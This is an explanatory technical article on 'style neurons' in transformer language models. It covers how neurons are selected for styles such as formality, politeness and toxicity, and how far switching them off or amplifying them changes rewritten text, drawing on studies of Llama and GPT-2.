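# Style neurons in language models and how reliably they control generated text

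## What is a style neuron, and what would count as reliable control?

A style neuron is a single unit in a language model that researchers have linked to one way of writing, such as formal, polite or Shakespearean prose. They usually make this link by finding that the unit's output is higher when the model processes text in that style than in another. To try to control style, they switch such units off or increase their outputs while the model generates text, then check whether the wording has changed. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining, and its effect ends when the intervention ends.

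The name "style neuron" can mislead, because a neuron may respond to formal text without making the model write formally. To tell whether a neuron only responds to a style or also helps produce it, one first has to know what a neuron is and how it can affect the words a model writes.

### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each step gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds two more vectors to it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream.

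The first addition comes from the attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one, collects information mostly from the tokens with high weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. This is how "Dear Sir or Madam" at the top of a letter can affect a word forty tokens later. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the original width. The outputs of that function are the activations of the neurons. The small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 neurons in all.

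After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Since the second step of the feed-forward block is a plain matrix multiplication, its output splits into one term per neuron:

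FFN(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ

Here nᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which changes with the input, and wᵢ is the neuron's vector of output weights, which is fixed after training. The neuron can therefore only add a multiple of wᵢ to the residual stream. Deactivating the neuron sets nᵢ to zero, which removes its contribution.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a term affects word probabilities. If e is a word's unembedding vector, the neuron multiplies that word's unnormalised probability by exp(nᵢ · e·wᵢ). The score e·wᵢ is fixed for each neuron and word, and the activation nᵢ, which varies with the input, scales it.

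In a simple example, a block has only two neurons and the model is about to open a letter. The three candidate words, "Greetings", "Hey" and "The", are equally likely before the block acts. For each unit of activation, neuron A adds 1 to the score of "Greetings" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Hey", while neuron B adds 1 to the score of "Hey". Neither affects the score of "The". With B's activation held at 1, the probabilities depend on A's activation as follows.

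| Activation of neuron A | "Greetings" | "Hey" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deactivated) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 84% | 4% | 11% |

With A off, nothing suppresses "Hey", so the informal greeting becomes more likely than the formal one although neuron B has not changed. People who switch off formal neurons to get informal text hope for this effect. But "The" in the bottom row also loses half its probability, even though A has no weight on it, because the probabilities must sum to one. Pushing hard towards stylish words therefore makes the plain words that hold a sentence together less likely.

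In a real model, a neuron in an early layer also changes the input to every later block, so its word scores capture only its direct effect. The scores are also only partly interpretable. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 top-scoring words of sampled GPT-2 neurons. The students could connect 37% of the words to some concept, such as units of measurement or food and drink, compared with 16% for random vectors.

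### Three things that papers call a neuron

Papers on steering use "neuron" for hidden units of the feed-forward block, single coordinates of the residual stream, and single coordinates of an attention head's output. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for a value that comes directly out of an element-wise non-linear function. Of the three, only the feed-forward units fit that definition.

Being strict matters because the architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a meaning of its own. If we applied a fixed rotation to the stream and undid it wherever a later block uses the stream, the model would produce the same text, but coordinate 300 would hold something quite different. Rotating the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, however, would change the result, because the non-linear function acts on each number separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and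 colleagues (2022) call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and add that it encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The rotation argument also seems to apply to an attention head's output, which sits between two linear maps.

The steering literature uses "neuron" more loosely. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) apply the word to coordinates of attention-head outputs, but also describe a shift of the residual stream as a change to thousands of neurons. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) change single coordinates of attention, feed-forward or residual activations. They avoid "neuron" because it traditionally refers to a row of a weight matrix, and use "atomic unit" for a column.

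The choice of unit can make a very large difference to results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is") while every unit outside the set stays at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller with hidden units than with coordinates of the feed-forward block's output. A claim to control a model with 50 neurons therefore means little without knowing which kind of unit the researchers changed. Percentages are ambiguous too, because a tenth of a percent of one layer of small GPT-2 is three hidden units but less than one residual coordinate. Changing a hidden unit also has a broader immediate effect than changing a residual coordinate. It adds a multiple of the unit's output vector, which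 usually changes all 768 residual coordinates at that point instead of one.

Activation steering, the main alternative to neuron-level control, adds a vector to the model's activations instead of selecting individual neurons. To compute this steering vector v, researchers run the model on texts in two styles, average the activations for each style, and subtract one average from the other. During generation, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The two approaches are similar because a feed-forward neuron also moves the residual stream along a fixed direction. But the neuron's direction is learned during training for whatever purposes the neuron serves, while researchers compute v from examples of the style itself.

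### Style against content

Style is the way a text expresses its content. "Could you please send the file?" and "Send me the file" make the same request in different styles. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) define text style transfer as rewriting a text in a different style while preserving its content and keeping it fluent. They study formality, politeness, toxicity, authorship (Shakespeare versus modern English), sentiment and political slant, each as a pair of opposed styles. Other researchers also treat personality as a style, such as whether a model writes like an extravert.

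Some of these attributes are easier to separate from content than others. Spelling is almost purely a matter of style, since "colour" and "color" mean the same thing. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron in small GPT-2 that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Formality and politeness are also fairly close to pure style. Toxicity is harder to separate from content, because an insult is often the point of the sentence that contains it.

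Sentiment is as much content as style, since rewriting "the soup was cold" as praise changes what is being claimed about the soup. Political slant is partly content too, because Democrats and Republicans may differ in what they talk about as well as how they talk. Success on these two attributes is therefore weaker evidence for style neurons than success on formality, as the neurons may track claims or topics. Experiments also need to measure both style change and content preservation, because a model that copies its input keeps all the content without changing the style, and one that answers everything with "Thank you kindly" changes the style but loses the content.

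### Why a style might have no neurons of its own

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Increasing such a neuron's activation to make dialogue livelier may also produce citations and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues observe that neurons that match one clean feature seem rare in large language models.

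One explanation is that features lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. A model might represent formality as a certain mixture of 300 neurons, each of which also contributes to other features. A more radical explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If features share the space in this way, they outnumber the neurons, so not every feature can have its own neuron.

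Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two numbers. When all the features occurred often, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The features then interfere with each other because their directions partly overlap, and this interference stays low only as long as they rarely occur together.

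The implications for style are unclear. Superposition favours rare features, but a formal register is common and affects whole documents, so it might have its own dimension in a model. That dimension would not necessarily line up with a neuron, and the researchers who built the toy network are unsure how much of its behaviour carries over to real models. Evidence from a trained transformer suggests that features share neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports that researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. These included legal language, a register, which appeared as a pattern across neurons.

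The question is still open for two reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that polysemantic neurons are not enough to show superposition, and that decomposition methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Arora and colleagues, using a better method for estimating each unit's effect, also found that about 200 neurons accounted almost fully for the choice of verb, so an explanation based on neurons can be as compact as one based on the learned features meant to replace them. However, their task tested grammatical number, which shows up in a single word, while style affects word choice, sentence length, punctuation and forms of address all at once and could easily need more neurons or a less clearly defined set.

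A search for style neurons can mislead, because some neurons will always rank highest on any measure of formality, whether or not the model has neurons for formality.

### From one sentiment unit to style neurons

The idea that a single unit might govern how a model writes goes back to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, a paper from OpenAI (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units and found one that predicted sentiment especially well. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 together.

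Radford and colleagues also tried using the unit to control generated text. When they fixed it at +1, the model wrote reviews of trousers that fit and a hammock that stays in place. At −1, it wrote about broken products and wasted money, although some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences. They suspected this was because the training data held over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

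Their result is a limited precedent for style neurons. The network was recurrent, with a single layer that updated one memory after each byte, so the unit is not a neuron in a feed-forward block. The network was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is about the most useful thing to track. In the samples, the unit changes what the reviews claim, so it controls content at least as much as style.

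Geva and colleagues applied the same sort of control to transformers. They picked ten feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 whose top words related to safety or courtesy ("safe", "thank") and fixed their activations at 3, a high value for that model. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, the toxic share fell from 58.5% to 30.8%.

The methods for finding style neurons came from multilingual research. In 2024 three groups, led by Tang, Kojima and Tan, published ways to find neurons that are active for one language and not for others. Lai and colleagues applied the idea to style in the same year. They recorded which neurons fire on text in each style, kept those particular to one style, and set the activations of the source-style neurons to zero during rewriting. Separating neurons by style is probably harder than separating them by language. Tang's method assigned roughly a quarter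 of the neurons to both Chinese and English, even though the two languages share almost no words. Formal and informal English share most of their words, and Lai and colleagues found that the overlap between styles was higher still.

### What reliable control would require

A few formal-sounding outputs are weak evidence of reliable control. Damage to a model can also be mistaken for a change in style. For example, a model that has lost some of its vocabulary may write short, blunt sentences, and a classifier may label them informal. Of the five tests below, the first three mostly address whether the neurons cause the style at all.

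1. The style changes in both directions. If raising a set of neurons makes text more formal, lowering it should make text less formal. Damage would rarely work both ways. The sentiment unit of 2017 passes, with some weakness on the negative side.

2. The effect grows with the dose. A larger change in activation should bring a larger change in style, at least over some usable range. It would be too much to ask for a straight line. In a task of translating single words into French, Ernst and colleagues found that the score of the correct answer rose and fell unevenly as they turned up individual attention-head coordinates, and that some coordinates they had expected to help did harm. Very large doses are uninformative too, because the output then converges on whatever words the unit happens to favour, as Feng and colleagues observed.

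3. Random neurons do less. The same change to an equally large random set, ideally from the same layers, should shift the style by a smaller amount. One random set is not enough, since units vary so much that a single draw may help or hurt by luck. A comparison with other plausible choices is also useful. When Geva and colleagues let an automatic toxicity scorer choose their ten neurons, toxic continuations fell only to 52.7%, so the careful choice by hand mattered a great deal.

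4. Meaning and fluency survive. Researchers usually check meaning by comparing numerical representations of the input and the output, and fluency by perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text. Both measures have flaws, but they catch gross failures. The ten hand-picked neurons that reduced toxicity in GPT-2 also raised its perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3, a modest cost which a report on toxicity alone would have hidden.

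5. The effect holds on new prompts. Neurons chosen on one set of texts may have latched on to the topics or phrasing of that set. Ernst and colleagues guard against this by splitting the examples for each task in half, choosing their units on one half and testing on the other. Prompts from the same source are the easy version of the test. Prompts on other subjects, in other formats or for a different model are harder, and they come closer to what someone who wants a dependable style control would need.

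## How are style neurons found?

All methods for finding style neurons start the same way. Researchers run the model on texts in two styles, record every neuron's activations, use them to give each neuron a score, and keep the neurons with the best scores. The methods differ in how they compute the score. Some count how often a neuron fires, meaning its activation is above zero. Others measure how strongly it fires, and one counts how often it fires more strongly on one sentence of a matched pair than on the other. These scores can select quite different neurons, even on the same model and texts.

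### Rules borrowed from multilingual research

To find neurons specific to one or two languages, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and measured p(i, s), the share of tokens in language s on which neuron i fires. They then rescaled each neuron's shares to add up to one and computed the entropy H of the result, which measures how evenly the firing spreads over the languages:

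q(i, s) = p(i, s) / Σₜ p(i, t)

H(i) = −Σₛ q(i, s) log q(i, s)

The sums run over all the languages. With only two styles, the maximum entropy is log 2, or 0.693. A neuron that fires on 60% of formal tokens and 10% of informal tokens has an entropy of 0.41. One that fires on 60% of formal tokens and 50% of informal tokens has an entropy of 0.689, almost the maximum.

Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also set a minimum firing rate, at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, because a neuron that fires only three times in the corpus, always in French, would have zero entropy but be of little use. For the largest Llama 2 model this minimum was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half the tokens of at least one language. They assign each neuron to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the minimum.

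The feed-forward blocks in Llama models compute each hidden unit as the product of two numbers, a gate that passes through the non-linear function and a second number that does not. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing whenever the gate is above zero. If the second number is negative, a neuron that meets this test pushes the residual stream against its output vector instead of along it.

Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, use a simpler count. They worked with translation models whose non-linear function turns every negative number into zero, so a neuron is plainly on or off. For each translation direction, they count the validation sentences in which neuron i fires on at least one token, c(i). Within each layer, they then add neurons to a set S, starting with the highest counts, until

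Σ c(i) over the neurons in S ≥ 0.95 × Σ c(i) over the whole layer

This formula does not compare languages, so a neuron that fires in every sentence of every language gets onto every list. That suited Tan and colleagues, who wanted to choose which weights to train further for each translation direction and measured the overlap between the lists afterwards. The formula is less suitable for style control, because a list of "formal" neurons made this way would include any that deal with commas or articles.

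The third method tests how well each neuron detects a language. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) average a neuron's activation over the tokens of each text, sort the texts from highest average to lowest, and check whether texts in the target language rank highest. They score the neuron by average precision. At each target-language text in the sorted list, they calculate the share of texts up to and including that one that are in the target language, then average those shares. If six texts are ranked formal, formal, informal, formal, informal, informal, the shares for formality are 1, 1 and ¾, and the average precision is 0.92.

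Kojima and colleagues adapted this score from earlier work that used each neuron's highest activation in a text. They used the average instead because they wanted neurons that stay active from token to token. The average also seems suitable for finding neurons linked to a formal register, which usually lasts for a whole document. They used 500 texts in each of six languages and kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest for each language, since a neuron that is reliably less active in German also carries information about German. They count 1.36 million neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 using only the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, so Kojima and colleagues must also include the outputs of attention and other linear maps.

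With only two styles, keeping both ends of the ranking would select nearly the same 2,000 neurons for each style. A neuron at the bottom of the formal ranking fires hardest on informal text, so it is also near the top of the informal ranking. When Lai and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for style transfer, they described it differently, as finding neurons that are active on source-style sentences and inactive on their target-style counterparts. They also say it requires parallel data, meaning the same content written in both styles, whereas the original method needs only texts with language labels.

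### Why the entropy rule found almost the same neurons for both parties

When Lai and colleagues applied the entropy rule to political text, nearly 95% of the selected neurons belonged to both the Democratic and the Republican style. Tang and colleagues found an overlap of about a quarter between Chinese and Japanese, which they attributed to shared characters. Lai and colleagues mistakenly cite this figure as the overlap between Chinese and English. If two languages that share some characters overlap that much, a figure near 95% is less surprising for two sets of texts in the same language.

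The figure also partly reflects how the rule works. The rule always keeps 1% of the neurons, even if no neuron in the model is specific to either style. It then assigns a neuron to each style for which its activation rate exceeds a fixed threshold, ignoring any differences above that threshold. If the threshold is 0.55, a neuron that fires on 90% of Democratic tokens and 60% of Republican ones counts for both parties, despite the large difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out the same effect for languages, where a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough.

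Researchers choose the thresholds. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes the rule as highly dependent on them and gives a minimum firing rate of 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, while *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the share of neurons kept from 1% to 5%. An overlap of 95% therefore shows only that this rule cannot separate the two parties at these settings, and the neurons may still respond differently to each.

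Lai and colleagues suggest that languages are easier to separate because they differ in obvious ways, such as script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the entropy rule among its methods, concludes that these models encode script more than linguistic structure. Formal and informal English have the same script, so a rule that works well on languages may rely on a signal that is absent between styles.

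Tang and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy on languages, measuring how strongly neurons fire instead of how often, and got worse results. When they replaced firing rates with mean activations in the entropy formula, it selected less specific neurons. For example, deactivating the Indonesian neurons also harmed the model's Spanish.

### Dropping the neurons that both styles share

Lai and colleagues kept activation strength and dealt with the overlap directly. For each style, they take the neurons with activations above zero, sort them by activation and keep the top k. If T(A) and T(B) are the resulting lists for styles A and B, the style neurons are

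N(A) = T(A) \ T(B)  and  N(B) = T(B) \ T(A)

where the backslash means "in the first list but not in the second". They tuned k on validation data, trying multiples of 500 up to 10,000. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that they used has about 459,000 hidden units, so even the longest list covers only about 2% of them.

Removing the overlap between the two styles' neurons raised style accuracy in 11 of the 12 rewriting directions. Accuracy fell only when rewriting Democratic text as Republican, from 40.9% to 37.5%. These two styles have the heaviest reported overlap, and the assumption behind the rule looks weakest for them.

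The rule assumes that a neuron on both lists has nothing to do with the difference between the styles. This is often reasonable, because a neuron that fires strongly on everything probably handles grammar or common words, and switching it off would damage the text. But a neuron on both lists can still track style. If its mean activation is 9 on formal text and 5 on informal text, both values may be high enough for the top k, and the rule then discards it even if no other neuron in the model shows such a large gap. When two styles use nearly the same neurons, most of the difference between them may lie in how strongly those neurons fire.

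The opposite mistake happens at the edge of the list. With k = 500, a neuron that ranks 500th on formal text and 501st on informal text counts as a formal neuron, though its activation may barely differ between the two. The size of the difference matters only if it moves the neuron across the cutoff.

Both styles always end up with the same number of neurons, because both lists start with k neurons and lose the ones they share. If the lists shared 95% of their entries, k = 500 would leave 25 neurons per style. Equal numbers of formal and informal neurons are therefore not evidence of how the model represents formality.

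### Scores that compare matched sentences

If two sentences have the same content in different styles, one can compare a neuron's activations on them directly. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Activation Modulation for Text Style Transfer*, do this with 500 sentence pairs. They add up a unit's activation over all the tokens of a sentence to get a(i), subtract the source-style value from the target-style value, and multiply the difference by a gradient, which measures how fast one quantity changes when another does:

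Δa(i) = a(i) on the target sentence − a(i) on the source sentence

G(i) = sum over all model weights θ of |∂a(i)/∂θ|

score(i) = |Δa(i) × G(i)|

Kong and colleagues keep the top 10% of units, or 409, which implies a pool of about 4,096. That matches the width of the residual stream in Llama 3 8B, whereas the model's feed-forward hidden layer is 14,336 wide. The "neurons" in this study therefore appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. They all come from the last layer, the only layer the researchers examined.

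An activation may differ between two styles without affecting the output. The derivative of the output with respect to the activation would reveal this, and multiplying it by the difference in activation gives a rough estimate of how much the output would change if the unit moved from its informal value to its formal one. The formula that Kong and colleagues print instead uses the derivative of the activation with respect to the model's weights. That derivative measures how much the activation would change if the weights changed, which is little guide to how much the text would change if the activation changed. They interpret a high score as a sign of strong influence on the output's style, but the formula alone does not support that interpretation, so steering experiments are needed to test it.

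Kong and colleagues also looked for units that respond to content. They prompted the model to change a sentence's content while keeping its style, computed the gradients again and selected a second set of units. About a quarter of the style units were also in this set. If the content set also holds a tenth of all units, chance would put only about a tenth of the style units in it, so the two sets seem to be related. Part of the overlap may come from the method, because both selections use the same kind of gradient, and a unit whose gradient is large on almost any prompt has a good chance of being selected both times.

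AUSteer, the method that Feng and colleagues introduced, also uses pairs but ignores the size of the difference. For each pair, one checks whether unit i has a higher activation on the positive example or on the negative one. With r⁺(i) as the share of pairs in which the positive example wins and r⁻(i) as the share in which it loses, the score is

s(i) = max(r⁺(i), r⁻(i))

Ignoring ties, a score of 0.5 means the unit moves in each direction equally often, and a score of 1 means it always moves in the same direction. Feng and colleagues chose counting because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, which makes raw differences in early and late layers hard to compare. On reasoning and maths tasks, choosing units by counting led to slightly better steering than choosing them by raw activation differences.

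Counting is risky with few pairs. With ten, a unit unrelated to the style has a 1 in 512 chance of a perfect score, so a search through 100,000 such units would find nearly 200 by chance. Feng and colleagues use up to 1,000 pairs for each task, which makes such chance results extremely unlikely. Most of their pairs contrast right and wrong answers, or better and worse ones. The set closest to style contrasts toxic text with safe responses.

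### Six neurons and several answers

A small example shows how much the rules' results can differ. The table gives the mean activations of six neurons on formal and informal text, and an invented gradient for each neuron.

| Neuron | Mean on formal text | Mean on informal text | In formal top 3 | In informal top 3 | Gradient | Size of difference × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | yes | yes | 5 | 0.50 |
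| 2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.01 |

All twelve means are above zero, so a rule that tests only for this cannot tell them apart. The baseline in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) has a similar problem. It selects all neurons whose activation stays above zero throughout every sentence of a language, which produces large sets that overlap across languages.

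With k = 3, the set-difference rule picks neuron 3 as formal and neuron 4 as informal, which matches what most people would choose by eye. But the result depends on k. Nothing remains after the subtraction with k = 2, because both lists contain neurons 1 and 2, or with k = 5, because both lists contain every neuron except neuron 5. Only k = 3 and k = 4 find the two neurons with a clear preference.

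Multiplying the activation difference by the gradient ranks neuron 1 first. Its activation hardly changes between the styles, but its gradient is fifty times as large as the others'. This ranking could be right if the gradient measured the neuron's effect on the output, because slightly changing a neuron with a strong effect may alter the output more than greatly changing one with little effect. There is less reason to trust the ranking with the gradient that Kong and colleagues define.

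The means do not determine the pairwise score. Suppose that in five of ten sentence pairs, neuron 3 has an activation of 6 on the formal sentence and 0 on the informal one, and in the other five it has 0 on the formal sentence and 0.8 on the informal one. The means are 3.0 and 0.4, as in the table, but the neuron is more active on the formal sentence in only half of the pairs, so it gets the lowest possible score, 0.5. It might be reacting to a single formal phrase that occurs in half of the formal sentences. If neuron 1's activation is 0.1 higher for the same style in all ten pairs, it gets a perfect score of 1.

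### Words, topics and sentence length

Single words are probably the easiest thing to mistake for a style. One of Lai and colleagues' examples of informal writing begins "i don't know. and my exams r not over yet". A neuron that fires on a lower-case "i", or on "r" used as a word, would distinguish this sentence from formal English, and any of the rules might select it if such spellings are common enough. The neuron would mark only a narrow part of informality, so raising its activation might produce more misspellings without changing the long sentences and polite formulas. Very common words cause a different problem for the set-difference rule. Neurons that respond strongly to them take up places on both lists. The subtraction removes these neurons, but they may already have kept weaker neurons that follow the style off the lists.

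Topic is harder to rule out. If unhappy restaurant customers write more about waiting times, a neuron for waiting times will look like a neuron for negative style. Matched pairs largely solve this problem because both sentences have the same subject. The formality, authorship and detoxification datasets contain such pairs, but the Yelp reviews commonly used for sentiment come as two unpaired collections. The set-difference rule doesn't need pairs, so it is easier to use but more likely to select neurons that respond to topic.

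Tan and colleagues found that Maltese shares many neurons with the Romance languages, which they attribute to borrowed words. Arabic and Hebrew also activated similar neurons, despite their different scripts. Neuron overlap between languages can therefore reflect shared words or deeper similarities, and the amount of overlap alone does not show which.

Sentence length affects some rules for finding style neurons much more than others. Tan and colleagues count a neuron as active in a sentence if it fires even once. A neuron that fires on a random 5% of tokens will do so in about 40% of ten-token sentences and 87% of forty-token sentences, so a style with longer sentences seems to activate more neurons. Kong and colleagues sum activations, which has a similar flaw. Lai and colleagues give "Sorry about that." as an informal sentence and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." as its formal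 counterpart. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every word would have sums of 3 and 6, which looks like a preference for formality, although its average is 1 in both sentences.

More data would not remove this bias if the formal version of a sentence tends to be longer. Kong and colleagues report that their average differences stabilize after about 100 pairs for authorship and formality, and after 500 for sentiment and toxicity. But a stable average can still be biased, and an average over all units can stabilize before the ranking of individual units does. Using firing rates per token or mean activations avoids most of the bias. Lai and colleagues also removed sentences of more than 120 characters, which limits the differences in length but does not make the two styles equally long.

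### Why the last layers?

In Llama 3, Lai and colleagues found by far the most formality and toxicity neurons in the last few layers, especially the final one. They concluded that these layers are mainly responsible for style. This is plausible because neurons near the end of the model affect word probabilities with little or no processing in between, and style shows largely in word choice.

Studies of language neurons found a different distribution across layers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Tang and colleagues counted about 7,000 language neurons in the second layer, only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues also found language neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. Both groups suggest that the early layers turn the words of each language into a shared representation and that the late layers turn it back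 into words.

The missing early cluster may reflect a real difference between style and language, since two styles of English share so much vocabulary that the model may have little to convert at the input. But the selection rule could also produce this result. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten would not change its firing rate or the order in which it ranks the texts, so the scores of Tang and of Kojima would stay the same. In the ranking that Lai and colleagues use, the neuron would rise sharply. Since activations tend to grow with depth, a single ranking over the whole model favours the late layers. An early neuron with activations of 1.0 on formal text and 0.1 on informal text may never reach either list, while hundreds of late neurons with activations around 5 move on and off the lists through small fluctuations.

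As a second piece of evidence, Lai and colleagues converted the output of every layer into word probabilities while the model rewrote an informal sentence, and measured how far each set was from the final one. The distance changed little up to about layer 26 and then fell, with larger changes for some words that they associate with formal style. But it also fell for the plain opening word "The". Much of the pattern may therefore occur whenever the model predicts a word, whatever the style.

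Kong and colleagues searched only the last layer, so their results do not help here. AUSteer's pairwise score is more informative because the size of the activations does not affect it. On a test of commonsense reasoning, most of the high-scoring units in Google's Gemma 2 9B were in the middle or later layers. Later units can therefore score highly for reasons other than their larger activations, but middle-layer units also scored highly, and the task did not involve style. A more direct test would be to divide each activation by the typical activation in its layer and then repeat Lai and colleagues' selection. If the selected neurons were still clustered at the end of the model, larger activations could not explain the clustering.

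## Does switching off source-style neurons change the style?

Switching off the source-style neurons moves rewritten text towards the target style, but usually by only a few percentage points. The evidence comes from sNeuron-TST, a method Lai and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. As far as they knew, it was the first attempt to steer a language model's rewriting through style neurons. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 without further training and gave it zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples. Each prompt named the two styles, supplied a sentence, and asked for a rewrite with the same meaning.

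The study covers six pairs of styles in both directions, or twelve directions in total. The test sets contain between 500 and 2,000 sentences. A separate publicly available classifier for each pair labels each output as in the target style or not.

The method has two parts. The first sets the source-style neurons to zero in every layer, except those that both styles share. The second, contrastive decoding, changes how the model chooses each word. Both parts affect style accuracy, so the full method's scores don't isolate the effect of switching off the neurons.

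### Deactivation on its own

With the source-style neurons off and ordinary decoding, style accuracy rose from 80.00% to 80.53% when the model rewrote informal text as formal, and from 11.20% to 13.63% when it rewrote formal text as informal. It rose from 79.50% to 80.06% for impolite to polite and from 14.80% to 19.37% for polite to impolite. In a separate comparison, Lai and colleagues report a rise from 47.67% to 52.63% for toxic to neutral and from 63.80% to 68.39% for Shakespearean to modern English. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points for neutral to toxic and by 0.9 points for modern to Shakespearean English.

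Accuracy rose in all eight directions with reported figures, but some gains were tiny. On a test set of 500 sentences, a gain of 0.53 points amounts to fewer than three sentences. Even after the clear gain for polite to impolite, about four in five outputs failed.

The text also became less fluent. Perplexity rose from 92.53 to 104.17 for informal to formal and from 105.35 to 127.26 for impolite to polite, and it rose in the other two directions where the study measured it. Lai and colleagues suggest that the model strings together words of the remaining style without forming a proper sentence. In their example, the model has to make "Both dishes were prepared with quality veggies" negative. With the positive neurons off, it writes "Neither dishes were prepared with poor veggies", where the two negative words cancel out.

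### Switching off the other style's neurons

The researchers also tried the opposite, switching off the target-style neurons and leaving the source-style ones on. Accuracy fell in all four directions tested, from 79.50% to 65.50% for impolite to polite, from 14.80% to 9.27% for polite to impolite, from 80.00% to 76.25% for informal to formal, and from 11.20% to 8.51% for formal to informal.

This contrast is the study's best evidence that the neurons affect style, because the two sets are chosen by the same rule, are the same size, and both make the text less fluent when switched off. If switching off neurons changed the scores only by damaging the text, we would expect the scores to move in the same direction for both sets.

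The pattern is easier to see if we ignore the instruction and look only at the output. Assuming the classifier uses only two labels, an output that isn't classified as informal counts as formal. The next table converts the accuracies into the share of outputs classified as formal or polite.

| Neurons switched off | Formal outputs, asked for formal | Formal outputs, asked for informal | Polite outputs, asked for polite | Polite outputs, asked for impolite |
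|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 88.8% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Formal or polite | 76.3% | 86.4% | 65.5% | 80.6% |
| Informal or impolite | 80.5% | 91.5% | 80.1% | 90.7% |
| Both sets | 78.4% | 90.7% | 73.5% | 89.6% |

Switching off the formal neurons made the output less formal, and switching off the informal neurons made it more formal, whether the prompt asked for formal or informal text. Politeness followed the same pattern. Switching off both sets always gave a result between those for each set alone, as expected if the two sets have opposite effects.

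Damage could still explain part of the drop from 79.50% to 65.50%. Switching off the target-style neurons raised perplexity more than switching off the source-style ones in all four directions, for example to 113.14 against 104.17 for informal to formal. The target-style neurons were selected because they fire strongly on the kind of text the model is meant to write, so setting them to zero probably removes more of what the model is using. But switching off both sets, which removes twice as many neurons, gave lower perplexity than switching off the target set alone in every direction (108.22 for informal to formal). An imbalance between the two styles therefore seems to hurt fluency more than the number of neurons lost.

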